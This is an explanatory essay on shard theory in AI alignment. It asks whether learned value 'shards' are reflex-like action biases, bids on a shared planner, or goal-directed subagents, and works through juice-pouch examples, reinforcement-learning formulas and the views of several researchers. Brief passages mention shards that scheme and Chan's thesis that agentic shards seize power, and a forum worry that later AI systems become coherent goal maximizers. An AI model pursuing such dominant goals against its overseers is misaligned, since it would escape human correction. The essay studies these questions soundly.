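# Are Shards Goal-Directed Subagents or Simple Action Biases?

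## What is a shard, and what is the disagreement about?

Shard theory is a research program in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. It offers an account of where a learner's values come from. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022 with the human brain as their main case, and they mean it to help explain artificial neural networks too. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoc, summarizes their view that human values are influences on decisions, built up by past rewards and switched on by particular situations. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

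People who accept that much still disagree about what a shard does once a situation activates it. It might be close to a reflex, or it might look ahead and steer toward an outcome, more like a small agent inside the larger one. The difference matters because only shards that plan can bargain with one another, scheme against one another or try to reform one another. Two agents that behave alike from day to day could therefore differ a good deal in how their values change later.

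### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. The learner, called an agent, can be an animal, a robot or a game-playing program. It acts, its situation changes, and it occasionally receives a reward, a number that is higher when things have gone well by a standard set by its designers or by evolution. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives each available action a probability based on the situation. In current AI systems, the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes these weights a little at a time.

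Credit assignment, the process of picking out which of an agent's recent actions led to a reward, is hard. A baby who has just grabbed and tasted something sweet may also have kicked, stared at a lamp and hiccuped in the last half minute. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview from the research group around Pope and Turner, suggests a crude rule the brain might plausibly follow: strengthen whatever computations ran during the last thirty seconds, except those already running just before then. This rule would strengthen the kick along with the grab. But kicking doesn't reliably lead to sweet things, so later rewards won't keep strengthening it, and Udell expects such leftovers to survive as rote tics at most.

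Artificial agents often learn by policy-gradient methods, which handle credit assignment with calculus. In the simplest version, once the agent has taken action *a* in situation *s* and a reward *R* has followed, the weights *θ* change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. A large reward gives a large push toward doing the same thing again in similar situations. *R* enters only as the size of the push, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone aim at it. That is why shard theorists expect a trained agent to contain the things that reward strengthened, and don't expect it, in general, to care mainly about reward.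 (It could come to do so, if thoughts about reward were among the things running when the reward arrived.)

A world model is the agent's learned representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions. An agent with a world model can predict that a cup will spill before tipping it. A planner is any process in the agent that proposes courses of action and chooses among them by their predicted results, as a chess player does when working through the opponent's possible replies. Many reinforcement learners have no separate planner and act directly from learned habit. But a policy network could in principle have learned to do some planning internally, and a well-trained habit and quick planning can look the same from the outside.

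### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby who gets hold of some juice. Early on, the baby moves more or less at random, until an arm happens to swing toward a juice pouch in view and juice ends up on the baby's tongue. The sugar activates the baby's innate reward circuitry. This is a reinforcement event, a moment when reward strengthens the computations credited with producing it. One of those computations moved the arm while the pouch was in view, so the next time a pouch appears, the arm is more likely to go toward it. We can write what the baby has learned as a rule: IF juice in view, THEN reach.

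This simple rule contains no prediction that reaching leads to juice and no alternative for when reaching fails. If the pouch is behind a cushion, the rule does nothing.

A rule like this is a subshard, one component of a shard. A shard is a set of learned, contextually activated computations that influence decisions and stem from similar past reinforcement events. "Contextually activated" means that the computations run only when certain inputs are present. If juice rewarded the reaching on some occasions and sucking at the straw on others, both rules belong to the baby's juice-shard because similar events reinforced them. In a similar example from Udell, loud crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to set off the reaching rule. Credit assignment strengthens the crying and the reaching together, and the two now work as a chain.

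Shards can concern things other than food and can involve thoughts as well as movements. In CHAI's example, a person's reward system responds when they see a friend smile. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to spend time together or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person toward the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

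The definition doesn't specify how similar two reinforcement events must be for their products to count as one shard. Apple juice and orange juice presumably are similar enough, but it is unclear whether juice and milk are. Researchers also have no agreed procedure for listing a trained network's shards. More importantly for this debate, the definition covers where a shard comes from, when it runs and that it affects decisions, but not what kind of computation it is. A single IF-THEN rule would qualify, and so would a process that compares five ways of getting juice and picks the most promising, provided that juice rewards had built it.

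### Three readings of the same shard

Suppose the child, now somewhat older, is playing with blocks on the floor. A juice pouch is on a shelf too high to reach, a parent is in the room, and a chair is by the wall. The juice-shard switches on. What does the shard do?

A shard may be an action bias, an influence that makes an action more likely in a context regardless of what the action is predicted to lead to. Suppose each option open to the child has a score, playing with blocks has 4 points, and the sight of juice adds 5 points to reaching for it. The child reaches, and the hand stops a foot short. The 5 points don't depend on a prediction, so they stay the same even when the hand will obviously fall short. Repeated failure could weaken the bias, but only through more learning.

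*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), a blog post that recasts the theory in machine-learning terms, comes close to this reading. It treats shards as cached behaviors, drawing on the distinction between direct and amortized inference. A direct method works out a good answer afresh each time. An amortized method does most of the computation during training and then produces answers straight from the situation, as someone who has memorized the times tables recalls a product without calculating it. The post began by asking why an agent trained on reward would repeat what was rewarded in the past instead of pursuing reward itself, and its answer is that policy-gradient training is amortized. This is a good explanation of why shards need not aim at reward, but it is weaker support for the view that shards never look ahead, since training can also cache a habit of checking consequences.

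On the shared-planner reading, one planner does all the planning and shards only influence its choices. Suppose the planner considers three options for the child, which are to keep playing with the blocks, reach for the juice from the floor, or tug at the parent's sleeve. It uses the world model to predict what each would lead to. The juice-shard then "bids" for or against these options. (In a network, a bid would be some signal that raises or lowers an option's chance of selection.) Let the bid be 10 points times the predicted chance of juice. Reaching has a 5% chance and gets 0.5 points. Tugging the sleeve has a 60% chance and gets 6, which beats the 4 points for blocks, so the child goes to the parent. If the parent is on the phone and the chance drops to 30%, the bid drops to 3 and the child stays with the blocks. The shard's influence therefore changes with the predicted outcome, which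 an action bias's influence cannot do, but the shard has not planned anything. It made no bid for using the chair because the planner did not propose that option.

A shard can also bid in subtler ways than by assigning points. It might bring a memory of drinking juice to the planner's attention and so change which options come up. On the shared-planner reading, the shard does this because it led to juice in the past and reward strengthened the habit, not because the shard has worked out that the memory would help.

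The juice-shard might instead be a subagent, a part of the agent that has its own goal and selects actions for their predicted effect on that goal. The shard itself would then search for ways to get juice. It could think of using the chair even if the rest of the child's mind were busy with the tower, work out that the chair has to go under the shelf, and drop the idea if the chair were too heavy. A full subagent would also have its own world model and its own workspace, where it could hold a half-finished plan apart from the agent's other thoughts. Pope and Turner deny that shards are subagents in this full sense.

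| Reading | Trigger | Goal | World model | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action bias | Juice in view | None | Plays no part | None |
| Bidder on a shared planner | Juice in view or in mind | Favors plans with juice in the predicted result | The agent's common one | Done by the planner |
| Subagent | Juice in view or in mind; may stay active for longer | Getting juice | Consults one; a full subagent has its own | Its own |

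The distinction in the world-model column is not sharp. Udell points out that shards are circuits in one large network and can share feature detectors, the parts of a network that respond when a particular thing is present. If all the shards use the same detectors, they in effect share a single world model. If a shard has only private detectors, it has its own way of dividing up the world, which guides behavior only once that shard is active. There are also cases in between. A juice-shard could use shared detectors for shelves, chairs and parents and private ones only for brands of juice pouch, and it would be odd to call that either a separate world model or a wholly shared one.

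### Partly a question of proportion

Different shards in the same agent may fit different readings. In Udell's account, the simplest shard is a circuit that responds to a certain input with a "rote behavioral sequence", and "intelligent planner" would describe it poorly. But large shards can become quite smart. They negotiate, and eventually they are "intelligent enough to scheme at the other shards". LessWrong's wiki entry *Shard Theory*, last edited in January 2026, likewise allows that large networks can contain shards sophisticated enough to be "well-modeled as playing negotiation games with each other".

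The phrase "well-modeled as" is compatible with many different mechanisms. Biologists use game theory to study how plants compete for light, even though plants don't plan. Similarly, a negotiation model may predict what a set of shards will do without showing that any of them has a goal or runs a search.

Udell's illustration has the same gap. A student turns down a place at a top law school, despite the money, because the school would feed an egotistic streak that the student dislikes. In Udell's explanation, the student's other shards use their joint control to keep the egotistic shard from being reinforced so much. An action bias could not have looked ahead in this way, but a single planner could have. It would predict a more egotistic future self, and the other shards would bid against any plan that led there. The story therefore rules out a mind made only of reflexes, but it doesn't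 settle which of the remaining two readings is right.

We would like to know how much of an agent's behavior, and which decisions, each kind of shard controls. Counting the shards of each kind isn't enough to tell us this. An agent might have ten thousand reflexes about food and one shard that plans. If that shard determines whether the agent goes into the kitchen at all, it has more influence over what the agent eats than the reflexes do.

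The mix may also change as systems become more capable. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum thread, reconsiders the theory for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a partial view of how they reach decisions. One participant thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well but is not much reassured, because nothing in the theory prevents a later system from becoming more coherent until it in effect maximizes whichever goal or set of goals has come to dominate. Another asks whether the theory is meant to describe only an intermediate stage, before the more agent-like shards take over.

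## Did shard theory's authors say that shards are subagents?

Pope and Turner deny only that shards are separate subagents, each with its own world model and mental workspace. In "Shards are not full subagents", an appendix to their 2022 essay, they describe a range from IF-THEN reflexes to shards that can plan, reflect, and query the world model to steer the future in a certain direction. They also estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one.

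A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer. This keeps the room near that temperature, but the thermostat predicts nothing, and it will keep heating with every window open. Many bacteria find food in a similar way. They swim straight while the food around them is getting more concentrated and change direction at random when it isn't, so they drift toward the food without a map of where it is. Neither system selects an action for its predicted effect, so a shard of this kind would be an action bias. Someone might still call both systems optimizers because they reliably bring about a result.

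That estimate concerns most shards, leaving out those that can plan. The appendix rules out a private world model and a private workspace for these shards, but not a goal. A juice-shard that used the child's shared world model to work out the trick with the chair would still be a subagent, though not a full one. The appendix is therefore consistent with the view that a handful of such shards run most of a person's life.

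Whether Pope and Turner describe shards as subagents depends partly on what "query" means. A shard might request predictions from the world model and compare them, or it might only respond to predictions that a planner has already requested. In the main text of the essay, Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. A planner chooses the course of action, and the juice-shard bids for plans that are predicted to lead to juice. That is close to the shared-planner reading. The appendix's wording, that the shard queries the model "in order to" steer, is closer to a subagent.

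### What shards share

One reader asked Turner whether shards were less than full subagents only because they share parameters for their world model, or whether he meant that even a very complicated shard with a long planning horizon, such as one for earning money in the stock market, isn't agentic. Turner answered that even the most advanced shards probably won't have private world models that they can query in relative isolation from the other shards. He said he had wanted to keep readers from imagining homunculi, little people inside the head, and that perhaps he should have just written that. He also said that he felt rather ignorant about how advanced shards behave and lacked the evidence to tell reliable stories about them.

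This answers the first half of the question but leaves the second half open. Homunculi are a poor explanation of a mind because they put more complete minds inside it. A stock-market shard that borrows its beliefs, memory and attention from the rest of the brain isn't a complete mind, but it could still have a goal and plan years ahead for it. Similarly, a company's departments can all work from one set of accounts and still want to spend the money differently.

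In October 2022 Turner made a broader denial. Replying to a commenter who had said that shard theory uses suggestive language identifying shards as agents, he wrote, "I don't view shards as agents", and quoted the appendix in support. But the appendix supports only the narrower claim about private world models and workspaces, plus the estimate about most shards. In the same reply he listed what he considered distinctive about the theory, including "multi-optimizer dynamics", moral reflection as deliberation among shards, and "values handshakes", or deals in which shards agree on a compromise. It's hard to see how shards could make deals without being at least a little like agents, unless "deal" loosely describes something simpler.

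On world models there is a real difference between Turner and Udell, whose overview, *Shard Theory*, came out a few weeks before the essay with feedback from both Pope and Turner. Udell leaves it open how far shards share their feature detectors and how far they keep them private, whereas Turner guesses that they share. Udell also describes an adult's larger shards as "equipped with richer world-models". Taken literally, that contradicts the appendix. It may only mean that large shards draw on more of a common model, but then "equipped" is an odd word for it. (Kaj Sotala, who has written at length about subagents in the human mind, goes further than Udell and suggests that separate stores of memory amount to separate world models.)

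Researchers could, at least in principle, settle this disagreement by looking inside a network for detectors that only one shard uses. If every detector turned out to be shared, that would rule out the full subagent, but it would leave open whether any shard has a goal and makes plans to achieve it.

### Which shards plan?

The agent's age explains much of the apparent contradiction between shards as reflexes and shards as planners. In Udell's account, small shards with rote routines belong to early life, and large shards that negotiate and scheme come later. At first, a shard can't influence what the other shards do through the body they share. Later, some shards can anticipate what the others will do and interfere. Even then, they can act only through their connections to each other, the movements of the body, and the process by which the brain trains itself to predict what it will perceive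 next. Pope and Turner's range from reflexes to reflective planners is compatible with this account.

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, who was not on the shard theory team, condensed the theory into nine theses. Chan contrasts it with models in which every part of the mind is a subagent that maximizes a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. In Chan's account, shards needn't be rational agents. Some are inactive nearly all the time, and by default they carry out strategies learned through reinforcement rather than doing their own planning or search. Yet Chan's fifth thesis is that "agentic shards" exist and will eventually seize power, whatever the other shards are like.

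"By default" removes the contradiction, since most shards could lack any search while a few have it. But Chan describes an agentic shard as one with a specific goal that it pursues strategically in all contexts, and a shard is by definition something that particular contexts activate. A health-shard might lead someone to walk past the candy store, choose a healthier restaurant and go to bed early. If it is active in every situation, we learn almost nothing from calling it contextually activated. One could reply that its context is any thought related to health, and that most thoughts are. Or Chan's wording may be too strong, and Chan did warn that the summary probably misrepresented the team in places. Either way, the theory's definition of a shard fits reflexes much better than it fits the agentic shards that are supposed to take over from them.

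Leon Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, from early 2023, is more helpful on how a reflex and a planner might be related. Lang separates two claims that other summaries tend to combine. In the simpler one, shards are influences that are rarely active. An active shard bids for the actions it favors by raising their log probability, and the network adds up these contributions. In the more ambitious one, shards use a world model and collectively pursue coherent plans. The second claim builds on the first by allowing the context that activates a shard to include a prediction of what some action would lead to. A shard that responds to predicted juice needs little more machinery than one that responds to visible juice, provided that something else produces the predictions.

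Lang also writes of states that a shard "likes". He explains in a footnote that these are the states that define the kind of reinforcement event the shard's computations steer toward. So a shard can "like" juice in this sense because of its training history, even if nothing inside it represents juice as a goal. Lang neither accepts nor rejects either claim, and later conceded that the wording could make it sound as though all shards are agents.

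One commenter on Lang's post expected advanced AIs to care about outcomes, among other things. The commenter reasoned that shards steer most effectively toward what reinforced them when they are sensitive to how the agent's choices cause that result, so they should come to steer by the agent's predictions about outcomes. Because these predictions are the agent's rather than each shard's, a person can hold that shards direct behavior toward outcomes and still think that one planner makes all the predictions.

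### Pope's internal agents

Earlier in 2022, Pope had described shards in a way that makes it hard to count subagents at all. If we train a three-layer network with the simplest policy-gradient method, we normally call it one agent. We could also call each layer an agent that passes messages to the others, or divide up the weights in some other way, and the training would go exactly the same.

The choice of boundary becomes interesting when the parts specialize. Pope supposes that the designers reward manipulating humans, solving math problems and helping humans, and that each layer can do only one of these. He also supposes that credit assignment is perfect, so each reward changes only the layer responsible. The math layer then never learns from rewards for helping, so it acquires no values about helping. Pope describes the network's behavior as a consensus among agents with different values.

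Real networks don't specialize so neatly, and their credit assignment is noisy. Pope therefore replaces the three agents with a continuous distribution over possible internal agents, each with somewhat different values. Shards are the dense regions of this distribution, where there are many similar computations.

If we can draw a boundary around any set of weights and call the contents an agent, then a bundle of reflexes is an agent. The example explains well how different parts of one network could end up with different values, but it doesn't require any part to search for plans. Even so, Pope calls the computations "agentic", and in his next illustration shards do things that a thermostat could not. A person with shards against stealing and killing has to choose a charity, and considers adopting classical utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total well-being.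 But a utilitarian shard would also influence decisions about stealing and killing. In Pope's account, the old shards don't want to lose their power over those decisions, so they negotiate, and accept the new shard only if it changes its judgments about stealing and killing or is limited to new kinds of decisions, such as choosing a charity.

The continuous picture also differs from the one in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, which takes shard theory to mean that a network consists of fairly separable circuits that each promote certain behaviors. The post contrasts this with a "one-big-circuit" view, in which each reward alters the whole network and so slightly changes the probabilities of all options. It finds that Chris Olah's work on image-recognition networks points more toward one big circuit. Blurred boundaries between shards are compatible with Pope's version but harder to reconcile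 with full subagents, since it makes little sense to ask whether a shard has its own world model if we can't say where the shard ends.

Besides the schemers, Udell's overview contains a description of shards that seems to need no internal agents. On this description, shards are what a utility function looks like in an agent whose brain is too small to hold a ranking of all possible worlds, and each shard is one term in the sum. A term scores outcomes rather than negotiating, and something else has to do the searching, which is the shared-planner reading again. Udell connects the two descriptions by saying that shards that negotiated perfectly would together behave roughly as if they were maximizing the blended function. That may be true, but then in the perfect case we couldn't tell from the agent's choices which description was true.

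### Reflexes and strategists in one interview

In a June 2023 interview with AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Pope compares shards to little classifiers, or to entries in a lookup table, that recognize a situation and introduce biases into a person's thinking. This is about as close as either author comes to the action-bias reading.

Filan objected that the theory seems to make people almost reflexive, when they evidently do very sophisticated things. Pope replied that the early posts had focused on simple examples such as juice, and that a shard can also respond to one's own state of mind and influence what one thinks next. For example, a shard might activate when someone is thinking in a rude way and steer the next thought away from rudeness. This makes shards much more widely applicable, but it doesn't by itself make them planners, because "IF the thought is rude,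 THEN think something kinder" is still a rule that could run without predicting what rudeness leads to.

Filan brought up a case that does need a prediction. Someone who wants to stay fit keeps the Oreos out of sight. Pope remarks that this would be pointless for a person who assigned fixed values to Oreos and fitness, since they could weigh the two whenever they saw the cookies. On his account, the more abstract shards are "doing a run around" the sight that would activate their opponents, and parts of the person are trying to control which other parts switch on. A lookup table could produce this behavior only if hiding cookies had worked before. If someone thinks of it for the first time, something has predicted what will happen when the packet is on the table. Pope attributes that prediction to the abstract shards, but as with Udell's law student, a single planner could have made it.

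Pope had become more cautious on other points. He told Filan that he used to think shards would make every trade that benefited them and sign every useful insurance contract with one another. By 2023 he thought this would usually take far too much computation, because it would require predicting all the future contexts and working out how much weight each shard deserved. He also rejected a story in which the brain's language region secretly wants to fill the universe with something like frog statues and predicts the next word only as a pretense. The story is about a brain region, not a shard, but it describes a full subagent with a hidden agenda, which is what he finds implausible. If Udell's scheming shards exist, Pope presumably thinks they are much less capable than that.

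### Does a shard have a goal at all?

The appendix allows for shards with goals, but some of what Pope says in the interview would rule them out. He first compares the learned classifiers in a brain to a small classifier that researchers attached to a language model. They trained it on only 200 examples to recognize positive sentiment, then used it to nudge the model's internal states so that the model wrote more cheerfully. If we instead searched every possible sentence for the one with the highest score, we would probably get nonsense that happened to fool the classifier. He thinks the scores in a brain similarly help shape what people do, but people don't try to maximize them, and wouldn't want brain surgery that convinced them everything was going wonderfully.

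If that is right, a shard built around such a classifier has no utility function in the usual sense, because its score isn't meant to be maximized. This is a stronger reason to deny that shards are subagents than the lack of a private world model. But it doesn't rule out every kind of goal. A process that compares five ways of getting juice and takes the most promising one is choosing by predicted results, even if it would badly misjudge a strange sixth option that it never considers.

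Pope's second argument is more radical. He compares a person or an AI to a finite automaton, a machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. The system pursues one goal in one state until some input or thought moves it into a state where it pursues another. He said his own goal at that moment was to explain himself well and not look stupid. On this view, which he calls slightly heterodox, he thinks we should not see goals as "binding" to a whole model or to a brain region.

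In this picture, the juice goal belongs to the child while the child is in a juice-seeking state, which the juice-shard helps cause. Behavior can therefore be goal-directed without any subagents behind it. But this is hard to reconcile with Pope's own account from the year before, in which different regions of a network implement different values and bargain over them. Distinguishing young shards from old ones doesn't resolve the conflict, because if goals don't belong to parts, they don't belong to large, sophisticated parts either.

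### The missing definition

Around the time of the interview, another reader complained that shard theorists used words such as "motivations" without defining them. The reader had so far seen nothing that ruled out modeling shards as contextually activated subagents with utility functions. The reader also called it a bad sign that the clearest summary of the theory, Chan's, had come from outside the team.

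The complaint is fair as far as the appendix goes. A subagent could activate at the sight of juice, rank outcomes by how much juice they contain, find the best plan using the brain's common world model, and then deactivate. It would have no private world model, and it wouldn't need a private workspace if it planned in the one that all the brain's processes share. One such subagent also couldn't contradict an estimate about what *most* shards are like. Pope's remarks about scores would count against the ranking, but they are one author's interview comments, not part of anyone's definition of a shard.

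Turner replied that the ideas he used to arrive at predictions were informal, but that people could still grade the predictions themselves, such as his forecasts about a maze-solving network. He agreed that the theory as a whole needed more precision, and thought that his team's work on that network had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of a "shard-based agent". Such an agent is made of shards, so even a good definition of it might not settle whether a shard is itself an agent. Lang had run into the same difficulty a little earlier. Turner had told Lang that shard theorists had not yet published their exact claim about consequentialist reasoning (choosing actions for their outcomes) in advanced AI.

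A later critic thought that Pope and Turner were so eager to reject the single rational maximizer that they overlooked the most interesting possibility, which was that simple rules could combine into larger units that grow steadily more goal-directed. The phrase "not full subagents" doesn't show how far a given unit has developed in that direction. Turner answered that his view had always been about how smaller shards build up intelligence, including agency, but he accepted that there was a substantial gap between simple rules and shards that negotiate. He said he had been writing pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect, but had got stuck and burned out before he could publish more than the introductory material. When people on LessWrong returned to the theory in March 2026, in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, they still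 started from Chan's nine theses.

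## How could a shard come to plan?

Pope and Turner's 2022 essay describes how ordinary reinforcement could turn the baby's reaching reflex into something that plans. When the critic who had noticed a gap between simple rules and negotiating shards asked what happened in the middle, Turner pointed to these passages. In them, the rules stay quite simple, and the biggest change is in what triggers them.

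### From seeing juice to predicting it

The reaching rule (IF juice in view, THEN reach) does nothing when the pouch is behind the baby. But the baby is also learning a world model, mostly by predicting what it will see, hear and feel next. (CHAI lists predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs, among the ideas that Pope and Turner started from.) At some point this model begins to represent things that are out of sight. Suppose it represents the pouch behind the baby, and the baby happens to turn around. The pouch comes into view, the reaching rule fires, and the baby gets sugar. Credit assignment strengthens the turn as well as the reach. Because "juice is behind me" was active in the world model when the baby turned, it becomes the trigger for a new rule (IF juice is behind me, THEN turn around).

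The new rule is as much a reflex as the old one, though a parent would probably conclude that the baby remembers the juice and wants it. A concept triggers the rule instead of a sight, but the rule involves no prediction about what turning will achieve. A baby strapped tightly into a car seat would strain to turn until further learning weakened the rule.

The next kind of rule does involve a prediction. To predict its next view, the baby's brain has to learn how its own movements change what it sees, so it already has most of what such a rule needs before reward strengthens one. Reward can then strengthen rules such as IF this movement will bring a juice pouch into view, THEN make it. Pope and Turner call this proto-planning. The same rule can lead the baby to turn around, lift a cushion or crawl behind the sofa, and it doesn't activate in the car seat once the world model has learned that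 the straps prevent those movements. It is no longer an action bias, because its influence depends on what the baby's brain predicts the movement will lead to.

But the rule only tests movements that some other process proposes. If that process proposes ten movements in a row and the baby makes the one that passes, the baby has done a very short search, and the juice-shard contributed just the test.

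Reaching a pouch on a high shelf takes several movements, none of which brings juice by itself. In Pope and Turner's account, a more developed shard queries a planner for a plan with several steps. This query could itself be a reflex rather than a deliberate act, following the rule "IF juice is in mind and no single movement will get it, THEN query the planner." Reward would strengthen this rule as it does the others, because earlier queries had led to juice. The shard could start a search that it has no ability to carry out, just as people press elevator buttons without knowing how elevators work.

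Several shards will be active at once, and a baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult would get neither. Pope and Turner expect reinforcement to remove most of this dithering, so the brain has to settle on one plan that takes the conflicting shards into account. It does so through the shards' bids. A shard's bid is whatever activity makes its favored plans more likely.

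The theory's definition of a shard, as computations that stem from similar reinforcement events, favors the shared-planner reading. A process that proposes movements and predicts their results is useful for getting juice, warmth and company alike, so all these rewards would strengthen it. By the definition, it therefore belongs to no shard in particular. One forum commenter also expected heuristics to reuse each other's machinery, because if learning favors simple solutions, a brain shouldn't contain five heuristics that each work out, slightly differently, whether the other side of the room is reachable. The commenter thought that general-purpose search arises partly through this reuse.

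### Greedy search and the high shelf

No one can check every possible course of action, even in a fairly small problem. Pope and Turner say in a footnote that human planning is more like greedy heuristic search. The heuristic is a quick estimate of how promising an unfinished plan is, and a greedy search extends the plan that currently looks best and discards the rest. In their account, the estimate comes largely from the shards, which respond to the world model's predictions about where the plan will lead.

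Suppose the parent of the child with the blocks has now left the room. There is a chair by the wall and a stool in the hall. As before, the juice-shard bids 10 points times the predicted chance of juice, and another shard gives 4 points to building with blocks. A third shard, formed by past falls, subtracts 2 points from any plan that involves standing on a chair.

| Step | Option | Juice-shard | Other shards | Total |
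|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep building | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 1 | Reach from the floor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Go to the hall for the stool | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Push the chair under the shelf | 5 | 0 | **5** |
| 2 | Go back to building | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | Climb onto the chair | 8 | −2 | **6** |
| 3 | Climb down again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Take the pouch | 9.5 | −2 | **7.5** |

The planner picks the chair, then the climb, then the pouch, so the child has a three-step plan before moving. With four options at each step, an exhaustive search would compare 64 complete plans, whereas a greedy search scores only 12 possible next steps.

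Because of this shortcut, the child never finds out about the stool. The stool is steady, so a plan that used it might have ended with 9.5 points, 2 more than the chair. But the plan's first step leads out of the room and away from the juice, so the search dropped it there. A subshard that responded favorably to the thought of the stool could have kept the plan in the search. Such a planner's performance therefore depends heavily on how well its shards judge unfinished plans.

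Pushing a chair doesn't produce juice, so the 5 points for pushing it must reflect an earlier estimate of what the chair would make possible. Perhaps the world model predicted the climb, in which case much of the planning happened inside that estimate. Or perhaps the child has got juice this way before, and the sight of a chair under a shelf has gained some value of its own.

### Three places for the planner

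Thane Ruthenis, who had discussed the theory with Pope and Turner, stresses how little the shards themselves might need to do, since most of the complexity is in the world model. If someone's world model predicts that a professional career will bring a salary that buys a lot of lollipops, a simple lollipop-shard will bid for that career. The shard only reacts to the lollipops the world model predicts, which in this case are twenty years away.

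Even so, Ruthenis thinks that a human mind also needs some mechanism for planning or search, and lists three places where it might be.

The planner could be separate from the shards, as the world model is. It generates a step, the shards bid for or against it based on the future the world model predicts, and a rejected step becomes less likely to come up again. After enough bidding, the planner proposes acceptable plans straight away, with little need for more bidding. This is the shared-planner reading with learning added. It implies that an adult's decisions could reflect a lot of earlier bidding even if an observer could find hardly any now.

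A bloc of advanced shards might instead specialize in planning. These shards would use the part of the world model that describes the person to work out what the other shards favor, then look for a plan that satisfies as many of them as possible. (Ruthenis speculates that willpower could then be whatever limited resource the bloc uses to overrule the rest.) The planning would then happen inside shards, though not inside the juice-shard, which would go on bidding as before. A shard that works to satisfy other shards would also be odd, since it's not obvious which "similar reinforcement events" it would stem from.

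Ruthenis also suggests something in between, where the most advanced shards agree on a common policy and each follows it when in control. Udell's *Shard Theory* contains a version of this, in which moral philosophy is capable shards' search for one rule that gives each of them what it wants in the situations that concern it. Each shard is indifferent to what the rule requires elsewhere. When shards are bad at such agreements, the person may alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. This option comes closest to a mind of subagents, because several shards must each be able to judge a policy by its results. However, agreeing on a policy doesn't give the shards a way to find plans, so something must still come up with the idea of the chair.

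### Changing course overnight

Ruthenis argues for adding a planner because people can change suddenly. Someone who has long donated to local charities and eaten pork may stop the local donations after encountering utilitarianism, and give up pork after seeing convincing evidence that pigs are sentient. If the same person had to live under a totalitarian regime with constant surveillance, they could work out which values the authorities wanted to see and display only those. Reinforcement seems much too slow to explain these changes, since a utilitarian shard only days old would have to outweigh shards formed in childhood. Ruthenis also points out that people can respond to almost any event they can imagine in almost any way they can imagine, and they can't have a separate shard for each case.

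The argument works well against a mind made only of reflexes, but it gives less reason to prefer one location for the planner. Once shards respond to predictions, new information can change what someone does overnight while every shard stays the same. Under the regime, honest behavior now leads to prison, so the old self-preserving shards bid against it. The evidence about pigs makes someone see a pork chop as the result of a killing, so the old shard against killing responds. The utilitarian is harder to explain this way, because the local charity's results may be the same as before. Ruthenis doesn't regard any of the cases as decisive, and adds that a deep trauma or the love of one's child can still disrupt the act someone puts on for the authorities.

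*Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024), which compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, raises a similar problem. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning and similar kinds of learning. But it also finds that the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local than shard theory suggests.

Ruthenis's planner also interprets shards. When someone who likes winning plays chess, the planner turns "winning" into "checkmate the king". Someone terrified of spiders can treat the fear as a nuisance to get rid of, or as a value ("I dislike spiders") that should guide where they go on vacation. A reader suggested a simpler explanation of the spider case, that the shard has come to activate in a wider range of situations. That would explain avoiding a cabin with spiders, but it's less clear how it would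 explain deciding to see a therapist about the fear. Ruthenis later developed the planner idea in *Value Formation*, which follows a toy agent as it develops from a bundle of heuristics into a superintelligent optimizer.

Ruthenis then identifies people with their planners, whose final goal would be to satisfy their shards. One commenter objected with the example of a heuristic that fires at thoughts of cupcakes, and a control algorithm that carries out whatever thoughts the heuristic rates highly. The commenter asked whether the control algorithm "actually" wants cupcakes, or wants to satisfy whatever heuristic is plugged in, so that a switch to strawberries would be fine. The commenter thought both answers were a bit wrong and saw no need to pick one. Ruthenis replied that the claim was about mechanism, and was true only if anyone who could read the algorithm of a human mind would find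 a distinct planner in it, with a pointer to the shards where a utility function would normally go.

### Are shards just a value function?

Another commenter under Ruthenis's post thought that shard theory seems novel mainly to people who imagine AI as planning and search. To people who know reinforcement learning, shards are what the pieces of a learned value function look like up close. A value function estimates how well things will go from a given state, and agents can learn one without any planning. The usual method, temporal-difference learning, updates the value *V* of each state *s* once the agent has moved on to the next state *s′* and received a reward *r*:

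$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

That is, the old estimate moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the reward plus the value of the next state. Suppose juice is worth 10 points and $\alpha$ is one half. The first time the child happens to get juice by climbing on a chair, the value of standing on the chair rises from 0 to 5. Having the chair under the shelf still has no value, because standing on it had none when the child climbed up. The second time, the value of standing on the chair rises to 7.5, and the value of having the chair under the shelf rises to 2.5. The third time, the value of having the chair under the shelf rises to 5.

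This matches the juice-shard's 5-point bid in the table, which came from a prediction that the chair gave a 50% chance of juice. Here the 5 points come from three past successes, and no part of the child looks ahead to the climb. The commenter argues more generally that this kind of learning stretches a value function over longer and longer spans of time, so an agent can act with increasing foresight while only comparing the values of what is in front of it.

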